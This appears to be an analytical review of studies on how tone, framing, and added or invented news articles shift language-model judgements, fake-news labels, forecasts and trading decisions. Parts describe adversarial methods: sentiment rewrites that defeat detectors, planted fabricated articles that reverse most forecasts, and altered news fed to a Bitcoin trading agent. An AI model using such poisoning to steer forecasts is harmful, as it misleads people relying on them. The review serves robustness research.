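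The equivalent for a forecaster would be asking it "Will the dockworkers strike?" in one run and "The dockworkers won't strike, correct?" in another. A tone test can avoid this by keeping the question fixed, but anyone comparing two tone tests should check that both use the same form of question.

### Do reasoning models escape?

There is some evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ignore gain and loss wording. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles with stated payoffs and odds, and sorted the models into two clusters, conversational and reasoning. Conversational models' choices depended heavily on the order of the options, on whether the amounts were gains or losses, and on whether the prompt asked for an explanation. These factors had little effect on reasoning models' choices.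 Among the leading commercial and open models, the choices of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff correlated at 0.86 or more with those of reasoning models and at less than 0.5 with those of conversational models. Comparisons between pairs of open models from the same family suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

If this held for news, a tester could worry less about most current forecasters. There are a few reasons to doubt that it does. The gambles came from only three base pairs. More importantly, the score that Ge and colleagues used for consistency between gains and losses is

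1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of runs in which the model picks a particular option. A model gets full marks if it always picks that option when the amounts are gains and never picks it when they are losses. This makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into debts, because anyone who wants the larger expected win should avoid the larger expected loss. It makes no sense if the two versions describe one outcome in different words, because then a consistent model would pick the same option both times. So the experiment seems to show that reasoning models handle losses as competently as gains, which is not quite the same as being immune to wording.

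Zhang and colleagues also report contrary results. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4 per cent of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the steady cluster in the gambling study, changed its advice in 32.6 per cent, almost exactly the average for all seven models. Its rate was lower, at 14.1 per cent, in a smaller follow-up with conversational prompts.

The most likely explanation is that a model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated payoffs. A model that does the calculation will get the same answer whether the text describes gains or losses. The advice scenarios give a probability but not the value of success, so their answers cannot be calculated. Forecasting the Halvik strike is more like the advice scenarios. A reasoning model can count the dockworkers and look up past ballots, but it cannot calculate how much weight to give a failed round of talks, so its judgement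 could still depend on how the article describes the talks. Chandramouli and Gernand's experiments do not help to show whether it does, because they tested no reasoning models and switched off Gemini's thinking step.

### Emotion in the case and in the request

None of these wordings was emotional in itself, although "400 people will die" comes close. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion directly. They took 4,678 morally contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and used GPT-5.1 to give the narrator a feeling without changing the action. For example, the narrator felt joy while "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" in one version, and remorse in another. Seven models rated the action's acceptability from 1 to 7, and four people rated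 a random 100 of the situations. The table gives the average change in rating from the version with no emotion.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

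Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative ones lower it, and that smaller models are more susceptible. The small models fit this pattern well, but the others fit it less well. Negative emotion slightly raised the average rating in two of the seven models, and positive emotion slightly lowered it in one. Larger changes in individual ratings can also cancel out in the average. GPT-5.1's ratings moved by only 0.12 on average under positive emotion, but the standard deviation of those changes was 0.82.

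The four people did not show the models' pattern, and Saim and Jiang treat this as a difference between models and humans. Four people is a small sample for that claim, particularly because their ratings moved in different directions. Under negative emotion, one person's average rating fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85.

The effects of particular emotions are more useful to someone designing a tone test. Remorse, a negative emotion, raised acceptability, and relief, a positive one, lowered it. Both effects make sense as inferences, since remorse suggests that the narrator knows they did wrong and relief suggests that they had something to fear. The narrator's feeling therefore gives information about the case as well as setting the tone. The same problem arises in news writing. "Halvik breathed a sigh of relief" sounds reassuring, but it also implies that the danger has passed, and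 a forecaster that lowered its estimate would be responding to that claim.

Emotion seems to matter less when it belongs to the person asking rather than to someone in the case. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before questions from six standard tests, without changing the questions. Accuracy usually changed little. Results varied more on a test of social reasoning, where a feeling could plausibly bear on the answer, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt. On medical questions, strengthening the wording from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference.

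Accuracy, like the Brier score, can hide changes that offset each other, but the results are still reassuring about users who vent at a forecaster. They are weaker evidence about articles, because a reporter expresses alarm in the same sentences as the facts, whereas a user's panic is plainly separate from the question.

Zhao and colleagues also found that placing an emotional sentence before school mathematics problems changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points in any of four models. Paraphrasing the problems lowered accuracy in every case, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. A change after an emotional rewrite may therefore come from the rewording rather than the emotion.

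In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative versions and had the model classify its own answers. Bardol reports that tone influenced answers on everyday topics but had almost no effect on sensitive ones such as justice and gun control. The paper's own figures do not support the claim about sensitive topics, which would have been encouraging for political forecasting. On those topics, 67 per cent of answers to negative prompts were negative, compared with 8 per cent for neutral prompts and none for positive ones.

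The prompts also differed in stance, not just tone. The positive version of a question about coffee was "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?", and the negative version called the same claim dubious. The model classified its answers by whether they affirmed or denied the claim, so the experiment is better evidence about agreeing with the user than about emotion. GPT-4 answered each prompt only once.

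### News articles rewritten by sentiment

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, came much closer to testing tone. They had a language model rewrite whole news articles with positive, negative or neutral sentiment, and gave the results to systems that label articles as real or fake. They then trained a more robust detector, AdSent, which gives the project its name. In the rewriting prompt, they specified the sentiment, told the model "do not change any facts", and asked it not to summarise or expand the article. They did not ask it to keep hedges or quotations intact, both of which matter to a forecaster.

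The study used 90 test articles from PolitiFact, mostly about politics, and 1,584 from GossipCop, about celebrities. Half the articles in each collection are real and half are fake. Tahmasebi and colleagues expected detectors to associate negative writing with fake news, so they began by making the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. The table gives each detector's macro F1 before and after this change. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a detector identifies real articles and how well it identifies fake ones.

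| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog, trained to resist changes of style | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted only | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

The trained detectors' scores fell the most, presumably because they had learned in training to use style as a clue. A forecaster is usually more like the prompted models, whose scores fell by about four to five and a half points. The prompted models' scores had less room to fall, though, because Qwen's was already close to chance.

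Tahmasebi and colleagues then rewrote every article in a neutral, a positive and a negative tone and recorded how Llama's labels changed. Contrary to their expectation, Llama tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, whether the emotion was positive or negative. Of the 22 fake PolitiFact articles that it had correctly labelled in their original form, it labelled 10 real after a neutral rewrite, 4 after a positive one and 2 after a negative one.

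Adding up the published counts gives a fuller picture. This is the share of all articles, real and fake together, that Llama called real:

| Version | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 73% |
| Neutral | 77% | 77% |
| Positive | 58% | 47% |
| Negative | 52% | 41% |

Neutral rewriting barely raised the share, so most of the effect is a penalty on emotional writing. The penalty is nearly as large for cheerful articles as for grim ones. If a forecaster discounts articles in the same way, alarmed and reassuring versions could both lose influence, and comparing them only with each other would miss most of the effect.

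An average score can also hide large changes in individual labels. Negative rewriting left Llama's F1 on GossipCop almost unchanged, at 54.3 compared with 54.4 for the originals, but it changed the label on 632 of the 1,584 articles, or 40 per cent. Llama switched hundreds of real articles from real to fake, which was wrong, and nearly as many fake ones, which was correct, so the effects on F1 offset each other. Not all of the 40 per cent is due to negative sentiment, because neutral rewriting changed 22 per cent of the labels. But the neutral changes went in both directions, while the negative ones were overwhelmingly from real to fake.

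These results depend on whether the rewrites kept the facts. Tahmasebi and colleagues had one expert in misinformation compare 30 rewritten articles, ten for each sentiment, with their originals. The share with every fact intact ranged from 70 per cent for negative rewrites to 100 per cent for neutral ones. In most of the negative rewrites that failed, the model had altered quotations.

The paper describes this as a reasonably high level of consistency. That may be enough for detecting fake news, because an altered quotation rarely turns a true story into a false one, but the remaining inconsistency would be a serious problem for forecasting. If the Halvik port manager says "we expect to reach a deal" in the original and "we hope to reach a deal" in the negative version, a careful forecaster should change the forecast. Ten articles per sentiment is also a very small sample. Even a perfect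 score on ten is compatible with changed facts in about a quarter of all neutral rewrites.

To test whether software could do the checking, Tahmasebi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each pair of articles presented the same facts. Its agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They consider the model promising but not yet a reliable substitute for a person. Another reason for caution in a test of tone is that a checker influenced by tone might report a changed fact when only the tone had changed.

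Another result suggests that altered facts do not fully explain the changes in the model's judgements. Tahmasebi and colleagues took the positive and negative PolitiFact rewrites and had the model rewrite them again as neutral. Llama's F1 on these twice-rewritten articles was within two points of its score on articles neutralised directly. A second rewrite could not have restored information lost in the first, so the emotional rewrites probably kept most of the relevant information. Articles can get different labels even when the F1 scores are similar, as the GossipCop figures show, but here the share of flipped labels was similar too.

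### Confidence after a sensational rewrite

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open models on three collections of real and fake news. GPT-3.5 had rewritten each article in four tones: objective, neutral, sensational and emotionally triggering. Their experiment is the closest of these to forecasting because they recorded the probability that a model gave to its answer, which shows how sure it was, and not only whether it labelled the article real or fake.

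The study measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is 90 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time has an error of 0.30. The objective and neutral rewrites changed this error by between −0.03 and +0.10 across the nine combinations of model and collection. The sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40, as accuracy fell to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original level without a matching fall in confidence.

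A harsher test rewrote real articles in the style of tabloids and fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. In the most damaging set, accuracy fell to between 31 and 41 per cent. That is worse than guessing, as it would be for any detector that relied on style, because style pointed to the wrong answer in every article.

Language models process text in a series of layers, and Singh and colleagues also read off a provisional answer after each one. With the original articles, an answer emerged about two-thirds of the way through, confidence rose too high, and the final layers lowered it again. With the sensational and emotional rewrites, this late correction largely failed. If forecasting models have a similar correction, articles written in an alarmed tone might make their forecasts more extreme as well as shifting them up or down, but nobody has tested this.

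Singh and colleagues acknowledge their study's main weakness, which is that sensational rewrites may be unusual text that makes a model worse at everything. To rule this out, they would need to test the models on an unrelated task with the same articles, such as naming the topic, but they have not yet done so. All the rewrites also came from GPT-3.5, so their sensational style may be unusually uniform, and the prompt used to set the tone did not include an instruction to preserve the facts.

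Larger models may not show this bias against emotional writing. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called real celebrity stories fake more often than real hard news, by 8.8 and 10.1 percentage points respectively. To test whether the lively style of celebrity news was the cause, Lai had 50 real celebrity stories rewritten as hard news, with their core claims unchanged, and gave both versions to four models. DeepSeek called 10 per cent of the stories fake in either version, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22 to 32 per cent after the rewriting. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors with either version.

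GPT-5.2's increase amounts to five articles, which could be noise. DeepSeek was noisy even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When Lai reran 249 real stories that it had called fake, it gave a different verdict on 94 of them. The experiment also used only celebrity news and only changed lively writing to sober, so it does not show what would happen if a sober report on pay talks became sensational. Still, its results make it unsafe to assume that the penalty Tahmasebi and colleagues found in an 8-billion-parameter model also exists in the much larger models that now do most serious forecasting.

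### From labels and choices to probabilities

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to forecasts, because a label changes only when the model's underlying estimate crosses a threshold. If a model calls an article fake whenever it thinks this more likely than not, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the label, while a move from 0.05 to 0.40 does not. So 40 per cent of labels could flip after tiny changes in probability, and tone could have a large effect on a model's forecasts without changing its yes-or-no answers. Choices can also depend on a threshold. A model that puts the probability of the Halvik strike at 0.40 may always choose "no", and one that puts it at 0.60 may always choose "yes", so their choices would differ by 100 percentage points when their forecasts differ by 20.

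Results about preferences are also weak evidence about beliefs. The gain-loss problems, like Tversky and Kahneman's original, stated the odds or a range for them, so they tested what a model prefers more than what it expects. Moral ratings have a similar problem, since judging an action worse is different from judging an event more likely. These experiments make it plausible that wording influences models in general, but they don't show whether alarming wording would raise or lower a strike forecast.

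The evidence from rewritten news is more directly relevant, because a forecaster also has to decide how far to trust an article. But applying it to forecasting requires assuming that a model looks for suspicious style even when it isn't asked whether the article is fake. A model asked whether dockworkers will strike might take the same article at face value.

If the distrust carries over, emotional writing would reduce an article's influence, which is the third of the four patterns described earlier. Suppose the neutral Halvik article raises the strike forecast from 0.25 to 0.40, and that emotional writing of either kind halves the article's influence in log-odds. The alarmed and reassuring versions would then both produce a forecast of about 0.32. The tone effect would be zero, and a tester would need to include the neutral article to discover that each emotional version had moved the forecast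 eight percentage points less.

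## Experiments on how supplied news moves model forecasts

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no experiment that gave a forecaster versions of an article with the same facts but different tones and recorded the forecaster's probability for a future event. The nearest experiments change a model's instructions, add whole articles or invent events. They show how far forecasts move for reasons other than tone, and a tester needs that comparison to judge whether a tone effect is large.

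Separate studies contain the parts of a direct test. Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote articles to change their sentiment, but asked whether the articles were fake. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the framing of Chinese headlines about the same event, but records how misleading and how severe models judge them to be. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) rewrites earnings headlines and records forecasts of stock returns, but the rewrites change the size or direction of the reported news. The forecasts also come from a regression on numerical representations of the headlines, rather than from asking a model for a probability.

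The Chinese study also surveyed 63,926 real headlines from January to September 2026. Suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once appeared in 6.8 per cent of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2 per cent of those from the news site Jingchu Net. In health news the share was 25.2 per cent across the three outlets surveyed. If tone does move forecasts, a model supplied with ordinary news will often receive headlines that could shift its forecasts.

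### A mood in the instructions

*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* comes closest to varying emotion while holding the evidence fixed. It used Qwen, an open model, to combine the predictions of professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. The numbers supplied to the model stayed the same, and only the outlook given in its instructions changed. The positive outlook raised growth forecasts around turning points and consistently lowered unemployment forecasts, while the negative outlook raised inflation forecasts.

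These changes fit the first of the four patterns described earlier, in which a gloomy mood makes bad outcomes seem more likely and good ones less likely. They don't fit the second, because a mood that raised every forecast would have raised the growth forecasts too. But the paper shows the results only as charts and reports no average shift or repeated runs of the same prompt, so it is unclear how large the changes are or how many are noise. The forecasts are also rates of growth, inflation and unemployment, not probabilities.

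The larger problem is still that the outlook was part of the instructions. An article written in an alarmed tone contains no such instruction, and a forecaster could recognise the alarm without adopting it.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) adjusts optimism inside the model while leaving the news unchanged. It shows that a change in a model's internal state can be enough to move a forecast. It leaves open whether alarmed writing produces that change, which a tone effect would require.

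### Adding coverage of a war

The best-known evidence that news coverage can bias forecasts comes from prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied 111 markets about Ukraine on the platform Polymarket. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Models made forecasts at about eight dates in the life of each market, and the team compared each forecast with the market price between six hours and seven days later.

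The models made forecasts under five information conditions. In the first, they saw a description of the market and its current price. The second added a price chart, and the third added English-language news instead. The fourth combined the chart and the news with a war map and traders' comments, and the fifth also added Ukrainian military sources. The experiment produced about 93,000 predictions across conditions, models and dates.

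The table shows the model forecast minus the market price, in percentage points, for the territorial questions seven days ahead. A positive figure means the model forecast a higher chance of a Russian capture than the market did. The figures for individual models are sums of the published components.

| Model | Market data only | Full English context | Ukrainian sources added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
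| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The English context raised the average bias by 1.4 points. The increase was statistically clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Flash. It was much smaller over shorter periods, at 0.1 points for forecasts six hours ahead and 0.3 points for forecasts one day ahead. All these shifts are probably small partly because the models could see the current price in every condition, which is a strong hint about next week's price. Forecasts made without a current price might shift more.

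Khandoga and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how much framing harms accuracy. Their design can't support that, because the full English context adds news articles, a chart, a map and comments together. With only market data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 3.5 per cent higher than that of a forecast of no change in price. It was 5.9 per cent higher with news articles added and 15.5 per cent higher with the full context. Most of the increase in that model's error came when the chart, map and comments were added to the articles. For the other two models, the articles accounted for a little over half of the increase.

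Even the articles alone add new facts as well as a tone. A report that troops have entered a village is a good reason to raise the probability of a capture, however it is worded. Editors also choose which advances to cover, and a newspaper that reports every Russian gain but few Ukrainian counterattacks will give a one-sided picture even in calm prose. The Ukrainian condition changes the facts, the language and the writers all at once. Its sources include casualty reports and 16 Telegram channels, all pro-Ukrainian and some run by serving commanders.

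The paper's evidence about wording comes from 444 written explanations of the models' reasoning. The phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near a mention of Ukraine. The explanations covered what would happen "if Russia succeeds" 60 times but never what would happen if Ukraine did. However, the territorial questions seem to be mainly about Russian captures, and a model answering one would discuss Russian advances even after reading neutral articles. To show that the news caused the imbalance, the team would have to find the same imbalance in the articles and then show that removing it changed the forecasts.

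Forecasts that cited the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank that reports on the front line in detail, got the direction of the price right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for forecasts that did not. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that the institute's authority amplifies the effect of its focus on offensives. But they acknowledge that models may cite it more often in harder cases, which would also produce this gap.

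The diplomatic markets tested whether extra text in itself makes forecasts less accurate. The English context did not reduce accuracy on these markets, and Flash's forecasts improved slightly, so the models probably don't get worse just because they have more to read. This result doesn't show that tone is the cause, because coverage of negotiations differs from coverage of battles in its facts and sources as well.

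### Three captures in 65 markets

Khandoga and colleagues found that when the English context shifted a forecast towards capture, the shift was wrong 64 to 72 per cent of the time. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data included the period when the markets were settled. This model had almost no bias when given only market data, but its shifts towards capture were still wrong 72 per cent of the time. They conclude that the error comes from the news rather than the models.

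A general fall in prices could explain at least part of this more simply. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, so most prices must eventually have fallen towards zero, and upward pushes would usually be wrong even if made at random. The team compared the error rate with 50 per cent, which would be the right standard if prices rose as often as they fell. A fairer standard would be the error rate of upward pushes caused by something unrelated to the news. The fall in prices could also explain why a model that knew the outcomes was wrong about as often as those that did not.

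With only three captures, it is also nearly impossible to tell whether the coverage helped when a capture was coming. Alarming reports might have been useful warnings in those three cases and misleading in the other 62. A forecaster that answered 0.03 to every territorial question would have looked excellent without using the news.

The team measured bias against Polymarket prices instead of outcomes because there were few captures. But those prices overestimated the chance of Russian captures by 3.5 points relative to what happened. Since the models' forecasts were higher still, the models' true bias was probably larger than the table suggests, as Khandoga and colleagues point out. They also say that the models with English context nearly matched the market's overestimate, but that comparison is inconsistent because the models' gap is measured from prices and the market's from outcomes.

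The market price is also a flawed reference for testing the effect of tone, because traders read the news too. If alarmed coverage raised both the price and the model's forecast by five points, the gap between them would stay the same and would not reveal the effect. A test with two versions of one article avoids this problem by comparing the model's forecasts with each other instead of with an outside reference.

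### Rumours and recent headlines

News does not always make a forecaster more accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from prediction platforms, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question opened. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Without news | With news |
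|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |

Accuracy across all six categories fell only from 64 to 62 per cent, as gains in some categories nearly offset losses in others. Each category has only 25 questions, so one changed answer moves a model's score in that category by four points, and the differences between categories may not hold in a larger sample. Of the four models, only GPT-5 became more accurate with news, rising from 63 to 66 per cent.

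Karkar and Chopra read the models' explanations to find out what had gone wrong. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June 2025. The model answered no without news, citing precedent, but yes when given headlines that described a rise to 150 per cent as likely. Tariffs did not exceed that level by the deadline. In another case, the model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would stay below 6,050 on 13 June, but changed its answer when given recent reports of "record highs" and an index "flirting with 6000".

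"Flirting with 6000" is livelier than "close to 6,000", but the wording may not explain the error, because the snippets also gave the index level and reported that analysts had raised their targets. The tariff headlines included a claim about likelihood, which a forecaster should take into account, even if this one gave it too much weight. Karkar and Chopra call these errors recency bias and rumour overweighting. They give examples but do not count how often the errors occur, so the cases are more useful as ideas for test questions than as evidence of a general tendency. A tester could write an excited version and a flat version of the S&P report, with the same index level and analysts' targets in both.

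The paper also reports Brier scores, but some of them can't be right if the models' probabilities agreed with their answers. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news, and the paper gives its score as 0.40. A correct answer with a probability on the same side of 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to the total, and a wrong one adds at most 1, so the average should be no higher than 0.34. The models gave a yes or no and then a "confidence", which in some cases may have been confidence in that answer rather than the probability of yes. A tone test should ask explicitly for the probability of yes. Otherwise, when a model changes its answer, its probability could appear to move in the wrong direction.

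### Revisions compared with people's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, studied how models revise individual forecasts instead of how accurate their final forecasts are. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, pairs 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news that appeared while each question was open, giving 1,613 pairs. A model forecasts once from the question alone and again with the title and headline of a news story. The benchmark compares the model's revision with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

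Yuan and colleagues recorded whether each forecast moved up, moved down or stayed the same. The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), agreed with the community 21 to 35 per cent of the time. Random guessing would agree a third of the time, so most of the models did worse than chance. The team also found that the models' revisions were usually too cautious.

The models did better when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best model's agreement rose from 34 to 49 per cent. It could often tell whether a headline should raise or lower the forecast but failed to turn that into a suitable change in probability. This is another reason to check a model's forecasts rather than its account of them.

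Some of the low agreement may come from the scoring. Yuan and colleagues describe the community's figure as the probability given to the correct outcome and the model's as the probability of yes. On a question that resolved no, those two figures would move in opposite directions even if the model and the community revised their views in the same way. The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so a model might give the same answer for 0.31 and 0.40, which would hide a tone effect of nine percentage points.

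When two of the three models tested were given every story since the question opened, instead of only the latest, their agreement fell by about three points. They also reported movement more often when the community's forecast had not changed. A tester who adds several articles to each input should therefore expect some movement unrelated to tone, and should keep the number of articles the same in every version.

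The human reference is imperfect too, because the community may have revised its forecast for reasons other than the paired headline. The date in the model's prompt also changed along with the news. Even a perfect reference would show only whether a model responds properly to new information. A test of tone adds no new information, which makes the comparison easier.

### Invented articles as a measure of scale

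Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how adding a made-up article to a forecaster's reading changes the forecasts. Both changed the facts, so they don't directly test the effect of tone. They are useful because they also measured how much forecasts move after a genuine article, a balanced article or no change at all.

Zhang and Stadie wrote an invented report for each of 183 questions about stock returns and 308 from prediction markets, and placed it first among five passages. Among forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from the report, it reversed 82 per cent for stocks and 74 per cent for prediction markets. For comparison, they also tested a genuine article, new to the system, in the same position. The table gives the share of decisions that changed. A decision is up, down or neither for stocks, and the side of 0.5 on which the forecast falls for prediction markets.

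| Change to the input | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented article | 64% | 52% |
| Genuine article | 22% | 17% |
| No new article | 18% | 7% |

The bottom row is the noise floor, the share of decisions that change by chance. For stocks it comes from running the same system a second time, and for market questions from runs whose search missed the invented article. The rows use somewhat different sets of questions and runs, so small differences between them mean little. A genuine article changed hardly more decisions than chance on stocks, but about ten percentage points more on market questions.

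The invented article also moved the median stock forecast more than the genuine one did, by 1.0 percentage point of return compared with 0.2. Zhang and Stadie conclude that an extra document accounts for about a third of the effect and the invented claim for the rest. The extra document's share is probably too high, because some of the changes after a genuine article would have happened without it.

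Lu and Zhang tested smaller models on 500 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. In one forecaster, a single invented article moved the probability towards yes by 0.13 on average, five moved it by 0.22 and ten by 0.27. Rerunning the same input moved forecasts up or down by an average of 0.06 and pushed 12 per cent of them across 0.5.

Their placebo of balanced articles raised the forecaster's probabilities by 0.04 without arguing for either side. Before correcting for this, five articles arguing for yes raised the probabilities by 0.22, and five arguing for no lowered them by 0.10. After the correction, the shifts were 0.18 and 0.13. A tester who compared an alarmed article with no article at all could mistakenly attribute to tone a rise that any article would have caused.

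However, the placebo is less neutral than its name suggests. Lu and Zhang print one example, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent. In its headline, concerns about the company's stability "loom", and the text describes subpoenas from two regulators and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in reserves. Such news, if taken as true, would justify a higher estimate. Because the example combines an alarmed tone with apparently invented bad news, the 0.04 rise can't be attributed to extra text alone. A neutral version of the same article would be a safer placebo for testing tone.

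Lu and Zhang's results seem to conflict with EvolveCast's. Both studies tested models of around 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the models changed their forecasts little in EvolveCast, while a single article shifted forecasts a long way in Lu and Zhang's study. The most likely reason is that EvolveCast used real headlines that happened to be relevant, while Lu and Zhang's articles were written to support a particular answer. Real news rarely bears so directly on a forecasting question.

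### How large a tone effect could be

Rewording an article that the forecaster already has will probably move a forecast less than adding a genuine article, which brings both new facts and a new tone. The reverse is possible, because the added article's facts and tone could push the forecast in opposite directions and partly cancel. Still, a tester should plan for a tone effect smaller than the difference between two runs of the same input. An effect that small will show up only in averages over many questions and repeated runs.

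Mistakes in rewriting an article could easily change a forecast more than the emotional framing does. Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 real articles so that it supported the opposite direction. This reversed 32 per cent of the forecasts that had disagreed with the new direction. They chose the facts for their effect, so an accidental mistake would usually matter less. But if a rewrite turns "no deal" into "no prospect of a deal", the change in the forecast may have little to do with how alarmed the article sounds.

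The results also varied with the model, the subject and how far ahead the forecast looked. Grok 4.20 reversed 97 per cent of its opposing stock forecasts after reading the invented article, while Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75 per cent. On market questions, the article reversed 88 per cent of opposing forecasts about politics but only 51 per cent of those about sport. Its influence on stock forecasts fell from 72 per cent for forecasts seven days ahead to 54 per cent for those 30 days ahead. If the effect of tone varies in a similar way, a test on sports questions or distant dates could miss an effect that exists elsewhere.

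The study also offers evidence on whether forecasting models treat emotional writing as less credible, as some fake-news detectors do. When Zhang and Stadie showed models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated, the models labelled 98 per cent of the invented articles and 46 per cent of the genuine ones as fabricated. Yet when the models made forecasts in the simplest system, 95 per cent of their explanations relied on the invented event and only 6 per cent questioned it. A model that labels an article as fabricated when asked may therefore still treat it as true in a forecast. This makes it less likely that the penalty on emotional writing in Tahmasebi and colleagues' experiment carries over to forecasting, although the invented articles here imitated sober agency reports, and the models might have questioned sensational ones more often.

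In Zhang and Stadie's stock test, most of the opposing forecasts reversed, but average accuracy only went from 48 to 52 per cent and so would have hidden the effect. In Lu and Zhang's study, five articles arguing against each original forecast worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37, a change that is visible in the average.

### Trading decisions

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested a system that reads news and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. For each day from 1 March to 29 April 2023, they added altered versions of real news stories and compared the system's decision with the one it made from the original news. The decisions differed on 26.67 per cent of days.

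A shift in sentiment was one of eight kinds of edit. The others included changing figures, reversing a story's implications, giving a different cause for an event and attributing news to the wrong company. The paper does not report results for sentiment edits alone, so the 26.67 per cent can't be attributed to tone. It can't be attributed to the news stories as a whole either, because a separate instruction also encouraged a bias in the trading system, such as overconfidence or fear of losses.

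The percentages are also imprecise, because they come from only 60 trading days, of which 26.67 per cent is 16 days. Even if the days were independent, the uncertainty would run from about 17 to 39 per cent, and they are not independent, because the system keeps earlier news and decisions in memory. Removing all eight kinds of edit lowered the count from 16 days to 13, removing the biasing instruction lowered it to 14, and giving the system a summary of past prices lowered it to 11. These differences of two to five days could easily be due to chance.

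The system returned 22.3 per cent with the misleading stories and 23.5 per cent with the original news, and Liu and colleagues treat this slight drop as supporting evidence of harm. But with misleading stories written by three other methods, it returned between 39.9 and 52.7 per cent. False stories are unlikely to improve trading, so the returns mostly reflect luck over two months in one market.

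The main results include neither a second run with the original news nor a run with only the sentiment edits. Together, these would have come much closer to a test of tone. In Zhang and Stadie's study, just running a stock forecaster again changed 18 per cent of its decisions. The trading system is different and may be steadier, but if it varied that much, about 11 of the 16 changed days would have changed even with the original news.

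## What forecasting tournaments show about tone sensitivity

Two public tournaments, ForecastBench and FutureEval, don't show how much the tone of a news article affects AI forecasts, because neither varies tone. AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people in both, but that doesn't rule out a large effect of tone, which can change a forecaster's answers a good deal while leaving its score almost the same.

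### How the two tournaments work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which it takes from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from September 2025, including whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of that month, and whether anyone would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices and economic statistics.

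Outside teams can enter systems that use search, extra training or several models. The institute supplies the questions and, for market questions, a recent market price, but entrants find their own news. Two systems answering the same question may therefore have used entirely different articles.

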